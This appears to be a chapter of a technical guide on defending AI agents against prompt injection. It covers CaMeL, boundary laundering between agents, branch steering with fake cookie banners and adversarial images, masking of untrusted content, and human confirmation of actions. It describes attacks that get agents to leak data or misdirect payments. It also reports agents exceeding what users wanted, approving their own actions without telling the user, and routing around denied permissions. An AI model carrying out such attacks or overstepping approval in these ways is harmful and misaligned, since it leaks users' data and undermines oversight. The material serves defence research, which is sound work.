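Microsoft's FIDES, presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is less rigid than a program written entirely in advance because its planner chooses one step at a time, using the data it is allowed to see. FIDES labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. It hides a tool's result from the planner only if showing it would change the label of everything the planner has received so far. A trusted supplier record could stay visible, while a stranger's email would be hidden in a variable.

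### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents without policies. A coordinator took the user's request, a second agent searched a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

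The first two agents followed their plans. The coordinator then inserted the summary, which contained the planted text, into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so its planner received the attacker's words as trusted input. The planner wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

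The researchers call this *boundary laundering*. In the *Kill-Chain Canaries* pilot, planted text also got through when one model worked from another model's notes. The researchers who described boundary laundering propose multi-CaMeL, which gives agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for values that the receiving planner can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used it separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 percent rate is probably low because the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited boundary laundering, so it doesn't show that the weakness is hard to exploit. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

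### An agent that has to look at the screen

An agent that works from screenshots needs to look at the screen to decide what to click, and the screen may contain an attacker's advertisement. Separating the part that decides from the part that reads therefore seems impossible. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, got around this by having the planner prepare for everything the screen might show.

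The planner writes the whole program before the agent takes any screenshots. At each stage, the program has the reader component describe the screen, checks the description against an expected state (such as a cookie banner covering the page) and follows the branch written for the result. The reader also supplies the coordinates for clicks, but it can't add responses that the planner didn't write.

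These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than 4 branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

The researchers report that their system retained up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks in a single try each. With the planner kept separate, the agent completed 62 of those 109 in at least one of five tries, which gives the 57 percent, but it completed only 31, or 28 percent, on the first try. First-try success matters more for tasks such as payments, because a clerk can't usually let an agent attempt a payment five times and keep the best result.

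The reported gain of up to 19 percent for small models has the same problem, because it comes from comparing three tries with one. On the first try, the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 51 tasks with the separate planner and 60 without it.

Zingrillo and colleagues made a fairer comparison with a newer system, COBRA, in October 2026. They allowed up to five tries for every agent on 361 desktop tasks:

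| Models | Ordinary agent | Separate planner and reader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in every role | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in every role | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with GPT-5 as the separate planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |

When the same model filled both roles, Sonnet 5 kept about three quarters of its performance and Kimi about three fifths. The improvement in the bottom row doesn't show that separation itself helps, because a much stronger model did the planning.

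FIDES can also run a computer-use agent, but it uses far more tokens because it calls the planner again at every step. Foerster and colleagues put its token use at 29.6 times that of an ordinary agent, compared with 1.88 times for their version of CaMeL. They also had to relax its restrictions, since a planner that can't see any answers can't choose a branch. They let it see yes-or-no answers but limited how often it could query the same hidden value, because enough questions would eventually reveal the whole value.

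### Steering the agent down a permitted branch

A program with many branches gives an attacker a new target, which is the choice of branch. In *branch steering*, the attacker uses false content on the screen to make the agent take a harmful path that the planner has already approved, without adding any instruction or step.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. Almost any plan for using the web includes closing cookie banners, so an attacker doesn't need to know much about the task. When the program queried the reader for the banner's location, the reader returned the coordinates of the fake, and the click led to the attacker's site. In a second attack, the researchers used the reader's weights to compute a perturbation for an advertisement on a medicines website. The reader then directed the click to one drug instead of the database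 the user wanted, and gave a plausible reason.

The researchers tried two cross-checks. The first compared the reader's answer with the page's code, which exposed the fake banner in a simple image advertisement but not in one that could contain its own code. The second used another model to check the answer. That model had trouble distinguishing fake cookie banners from real ones without also flagging harmless tasks, and it missed the perturbation even at a strict setting.

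CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to an agent that works by clicking, because a click has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues concluded that any defence of the data in such an agent would have to be probabilistic. COBRA, which several of the same researchers helped to build, challenges that conclusion by checking what a click sends over the network instead of the click itself. Before the run, the planner lists the websites, operations and values that each branch may use. Software outside the models then intercepts every web request and tool call and blocks any that the current branch doesn't allow.

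On the researchers' own benchmark, branch steering and related attacks succeeded in 94.4 percent of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5 percent against an agent whose only defense was a separate planner. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full benchmark, but only 74 of them could be run against the other two agents. It retained 97 percent of the task performance of the agent with a separate planner, which itself performed worse than an ordinary agent.

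The zero is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark counts an attack as successful when a harmful action violates the limits in force at that moment, and COBRA enforces those limits. Its protection also depends on how detailed the limits are. In a test on WASP, a set of attacks planted on test websites, COBRA first had only a list of the websites the agent could contact. It stopped all 5 attacks that led to another site but none of the 14 that misused the same site. With a list of each site's operations, it stopped all 19. Few companies will have such a list for every website their agent visits. Lists produced automatically by a crawler covered everything needed for about 70 percent of the tasks tested.

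Some facts never appear in a network request. If an online shop's checkout sends only item numbers, COBRA has to get the price from the screen, where an advertisement might display a false one. COBRA also cannot check a desktop program that writes directly to a file, as some accounting software might do when it stores the merchant's bank details.

### Covering up the untrusted parts

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to let the planner see a web page without the parts that outsiders control. Software uses the page's code to replace reviews, advertisements and similar regions, including images, with labelled blanks. The agent can still navigate by the menus and buttons. If it needs information from a covered region, it queries a reader, which can return only a yes or no, a number, a date or one of a set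 of options.

In tests with three commercial models on ten purpose-built websites, the agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. None of the WASP attacks succeeded. On GitLab, a real application, the agent couldn't do tasks that needed free text from a covered region, such as explaining what feature somebody had requested. It could do these tasks when the user was able to approve each piece of text first.

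This keeps the agent far more useful than planning blind does, but it relies on an honest website owner and correct labels. When a language model wrote the labels from the structure of the page, it missed no untrusted regions on Reddit. On GitLab, it missed 8.5 percent of the region types that either it or human labellers had marked. The defence does not cover missed regions, so an attacker could plant an instruction there. Even with perfect labels, the reader can return a false yes or a wrong number.

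Masking doesn't help much with a scanned invoice, because the whole page comes from outside. The agent would get a blank page and have to ask for the amount and the account, which brings back the problem of false values.

### What the guarantee covers

For an agent with a separate planner, the formal guarantee is that

every tool call the agent makes is one that its plan allows, and the plan depends only on the user's request and trusted descriptions

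This holds whatever the untrusted content says and however badly the reader behaves, which no filter or training method can promise. With policies, the guarantee also covers arguments, because no call runs unless its policy allows it. It doesn't establish that the plan is sensible, that the values are true, or that the policies forbid everything harmful. It also rests on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
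|---|---|
| The request comes from the user | The user pastes in a stranger's text, or a microphone picks up somebody else's command |
| Descriptions of tools and websites are honest | A malicious provider writes instructions into a description that the planner receives |
| The policies are correct | A rule leaves out a tool, or a field that holds a recipient |
| The labels are correct | An advertisement gets the same label as the trusted page around it |
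| Untrusted text stays out of instructions | One agent includes it in a request to another |
| The tools do what the call asks | A compromised server receives a normal call and does something else |

Policies can fail because of small details. *The Same Zero* describes a check, separate from CaMeL, that looked for an email's recipient in fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". The benchmark's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check missed them. Foerster and colleagues say that writing policies takes expertise and that there is no automatic way to derive them. CaMeL's developers also acknowledge that users must write and maintain them.

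Labelling has the same problem as marking untrusted content: one screenshot or recording can mix several sources. The masking method can separate these sources only because a webpage has code behind it, which a photograph or recording lacks. None of these experiments used sound.

A mislabelled voice could do more damage than a mislabelled advertisement, because a voice agent's planner takes its instructions from speech. If the software labels a hidden command as part of the clerk's request, the planner will write a plan to carry it out, and the guarantee will then protect that plan.

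## When does asking a person to confirm an action help?

A forged account number can pass every policy, and a hidden command can end up in the plan itself. The last chance to stop the payment is then a person who looks at it before the money moves. *Action confirmation* holds a proposed action until somebody approves it. In the agent's loop, it comes between the parsed action, a, and the environment's response, T:

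E′ = T(E, a) if a person approves a, and otherwise E′ = E

A clerk who is asked to confirm a payment can refuse a wrong one, whatever caused the error. This works only if the confirmation prompt appears and the clerk notices the error.

### Who decides that a prompt is needed?

The simplest arrangement lets the model decide when to ask for confirmation, as OpenAI did with Operator, the browser agent it released in January 2025. Willison, in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes the agent's instructions, which Johann Rehberger had obtained. Under them, the model was to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not to ask before intermediate steps, such as putting something in a basket.

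A model can apply such an instruction on a website for which nobody has written rules. But it decides using the same input that may have hijacked it. If one line on the altered invoice can get the model to change the bank details, another might convince it that the head of purchasing has already approved the change. **A model that may be under an attacker's control should not decide alone whether to ask.**

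A second model can approve or block actions in place of a person, provided the attacker can't reach it the same way. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate classifier checks riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results of its tools. Planted instructions usually arrive in those results, and without the agent's text, the agent's justifications for a bad action can't influence the classifier.

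When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, it still let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

Fixed rules are harder to manipulate, because no wording on an invoice can change them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks everything on a deny list, lets low-risk actions through and sends the rest to a person. For the invoice agent, a rule in the accounts system could require approval for every change of bank details. If the agent works by clicking, the software first has to work out what each click does, which is often difficult.

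### What current products ask about

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describe three different arrangements:

| Product | Who decides | What leads to a prompt | When the user should watch | What is off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | The model | Purchases, emails, deletions | On some sites, such as email | Banking transactions, buying or selling stocks |
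| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | The model | Purchases, emails, changes to sharing permissions | When logged in to email or a bank, for example | Account transfers, gambling |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | Fixed rules, then a second model | Three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session | Advised for high-stakes changes to live systems | Sending code or secrets outside, unless the user leaves auto mode |

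OpenAI enforces its "watch mode" by pausing the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. The refusals are less strict than the table suggests, because they depend on training. ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, in 89 percent of tests, compared with 98 percent for the later version of Operator.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. Users of these products will therefore be asked to confirm fewer actions.

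A permission setting's name doesn't always show whether the user or the agent decides. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five OpenAI and Anthropic agents in May and June 2026. When set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes approved its own actions, such as creating an email draft, without notifying the user. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission. Its agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser and opened Gmail without asking. This is consistent with OpenAI's system card, which describes questions that the model itself chooses to ask before finishing an action.

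With GPT-5.4, OpenAI gave developers more of the responsibility for deciding when a person must confirm an action. IT Brief UK reports that they can set their own confirmation policies based on how much risk they accept. In *Using GPT-5.4*, OpenAI advises them to keep a person involved in high-impact actions.

Microsoft argued in a response to NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Microsoft gave the approvals feature in Copilot Studio as an example. Google's design for Chrome likewise reserves confirmation prompts for sensitive steps. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers either a simple approval or a handover that lets a person change the action's details before it runs.

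### A thousand hijacked actions

*Confirmation recall* is the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent asks the user first. OpenAI measured it at 92 percent for Operator, on 607 tasks in 20 categories. The figure for ChatGPT agent was 91 percent, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For financial transactions, changes to permissions and high-stakes messages, it was between 99.9 and 100 percent.

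OpenAI measured recall, or how often the model asks for confirmation when it should, to assess protection against the model's own mistakes. An attacker who hijacks the model may also stop it from asking, so recall could be much lower during an attack.

Suppose, though, that it stays at 92 percent, and that users refuse 60 percent of the hijacked actions they are asked about. With N hijacked actions, recall r and refusal rate d:

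actions that go through = N(1 − r · d)

Of 1,000 actions, 1,000 × (1 − 0.92 × 0.60) = 448 got through. Only 80 of these did so without a prompt, and a person approved the other 368.

The table varies both numbers:

| Prompts appear for | Users refuse 14% | Users refuse 45% | Users refuse 60% | Users refuse 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of hijacked actions | 930 | 775 | 700 | 620 |
| 92% | 871 | 586 | 448 | 301 |
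| 100% | 860 | 550 | 400 | 240 |

Perfect recall would reduce the number of actions that get through from 448 to 400, whereas perfect refusal would reduce it to 80. Each percentage point of recall stops 6 more actions, and each point of refusal stops 9.2. In general, improving the weaker number helps more. If an attack suppressed nearly all the prompts, recall would become the weaker number, and even the most careful clerk could stop few of the actions.

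OpenAI wrote in 2025 that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 percent. If Operator asks for confirmation before 92 percent of those mistakes, users would have to catch about 98 percent of the ones they are asked about to achieve that reduction. Studies of real people have not found detection rates close to that.

### How carefully do people look?

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. An earlier Anthropic post gave 93 percent. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so high approval rates alone don't prove that users are careless.

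Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The researchers replaced one permission prompt in a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and testers refused only 6 of the commands it allowed.

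The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for a product with fewer prompts. Even so, the drop over a session is what researchers call *approval fatigue*, in which people get used to approving and stop checking.

The two numbers in the formula are linked because users who see more prompts tire of them and refuse a smaller share. If 92 percent of hijacked actions lead to a prompt and users refuse 17 percent of those, 844 out of 1,000 hijacked actions go through. If the company raises recall to 100 percent by asking about every action, and fatigue cuts refusals to 5 percent, 950 go through, so the extra prompts make the company less safe.

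*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them, the action was approved automatically, often because the user had switched prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. An attacker could also deliberately tire users by having an agent first ask them to confirm many harmless actions. The Singapore Consensus describes Google DeepMind research that anticipates such attacks.

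People also miss problems when they see few prompts. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate from CVs, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. With a single warning at the start, participants noticed something questionable in 8.6 percent of cases. The rate was 20 percent with a permanent reminder beside each reply and 25 percent with an alert that interrupted the work.

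Supervising a computer-use agent may be harder still, because the user has to follow the agent's written plan and its actions on screen at the same time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this kind of supervision on manipulative interfaces, such as pages with unwanted options already selected. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. But they paid less attention to the page, noticed fewer of the tricks and found the work more demanding.

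A person's confidence doesn't show whether they have checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied widely.

### Fewer prompts, and time to undo

The usual response to approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. An agent in a sandbox can act without asking, as long as its actions stay inside the sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent.

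A person can also approve a whole plan at once. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single actions, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. Some of those rejections will be about how to do the work rather than safety. If a person approves the plan before the agent opens the invoice, the invoice can still lead the agent to do something outside the plan, unless something forces the agent to keep to it.

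Risk tiers reserve prompts for actions that could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse. The accounts department might use these:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Look up a supplier | No prompt |
| Pay an unchanged account, within the order | No prompt, but hold the payment until the due date |
| Pay more than the order allows | Ask the clerk |
| Change bank details | Ask a second person, who phones the merchant first |
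| Send the supplier list outside the company | Refuse |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating the person who approves from anyone who benefits from the agent's output. Accountants have long had similar rules for payments. This separation would also help with the employee who submits invoices from his own company.

For reversible actions, a delay and an undo button may work better than asking the user to confirm. When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 ordinary tasks, it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and users could have reversed 8 of them within minutes. The other 5 included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Users also can't undo a leak, such as a supplier list that a stranger has already received.

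A delay helps only if somebody has a reason to look before it ends. The company could hold the first payment to any new account for three days and phone the merchant on the number it had on file before the change. If this check led the company to reverse half of the 448 hijacked actions in the example, 224 would remain. An automatic email to the merchant would be a poor substitute for the call because the forger may control the mailbox.

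### What the prompt should show

In the examples that OpenAI published for Operator, the model itself wrote the question, such as whether to send the email it had drafted. A hijacked model can write a misleading one. Trusted code should therefore build the prompt from the actual tool call and the company's records:

| What the clerk needs to know | What a hijacked model might write | What trusted code would show |
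|---|---|---|
| Payee | The paper merchant | The full account number, and the account holder's name if the bank supplies it |
| Amount | As invoiced | 4,800 euros, on an order for up to 5,000 |
| Changed field | Supplier record updated | Bank account replaced, with the old and new numbers |
| Source of the change | Supplier's request | A line in a scan that arrived by email this morning |
| Reversible? | Yes | Only until the bank sends the money |

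The row about the source is the hardest to fill in, but it may be the most useful. If the bank details have already changed, a prompt about the payment alone would look correct because it would show the right merchant, the right amount and the account on file. The clerk also needs to know that the account on file changed within the last hour.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what led to them. In their example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into the file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

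The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, with one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
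| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step added a sentence explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This may also have helped, but the study was too small to establish this. The estimated improvement was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

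Even with the short description, people refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, far more than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment. This is probably because half of the requests they saw were unsafe and reviewing them was their only task. A clerk who sees one forged invoice a year would probably do worse with any of the four prompts. A clearer display can also mislead people. Hossain and colleagues note that an interface tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find an agent's errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

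The facts in the prompts came from a monitor that logs the agent's calls and tracks which sources the agent used to build each file. In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 89 percent of 120 unsafe actions. Letting it block actions on its own reduced the number of attacks in which one agent acted unsafely from 52 to 6 out of 120, and the number of harmless jobs that agent completed from 104 to 100. With incomplete logs, the agent completed only about 77 percent of the harmless jobs. These results suggest letting software decide the clear cases and asking people about those where the evidence is incomplete.

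The approval should apply only to the call that the clerk reviewed. If the amount or the account changes afterwards, or a page changes before the click, the software should ask again. A refusal needs to cover other ways of getting the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. An agent might have a shop's own assistant complete a purchase that the user refused.

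### When nobody can answer, or the attacker can

If the invoice agent works at night, nobody is there to approve its actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause when it gets no answer. In unattended runs, Claude Code ends the session after too many blocked actions. Watch mode can't be used overnight because it pauses whenever the user leaves.

A company can put the held payments in a queue for the morning, but a clerk who finds 60 of them at nine o'clock has the same problem as a developer after 50 prompts. The queue is manageable only if the risk tiers keep it short. Held actions can also go out of date, so the software needs to check the order and the supplier's record again after approval.

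The confirmation prompt must also appear somewhere the agent can't reach. If an approval window opens on the desktop that a computer-use agent controls, the agent can click the button itself. If the person approves by opening a link in an email, an agent with access to the inbox can open the link.

Spoken confirmation is easier for an attacker to fake, because a voice agent may take the answer from the same microphone that picked up the hidden command. An attacker who can play a command near the device can also play a reply that approves it, and might put both in one recording. If the agent checks the speaker's voice, a cloned or replayed voice may still pass.

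A spoken question is a poor way to check an account number, even with no attacker in the room, because few people will compare twenty digits from memory. A safer design would show the payee and amount on the clerk's phone and wait for the clerk to confirm with a tap. A caller to a bank's voice agent could confirm in the bank's app. If the caller doesn't have the app, the bank could call back on the number it has on file, provided nobody has recently changed it.
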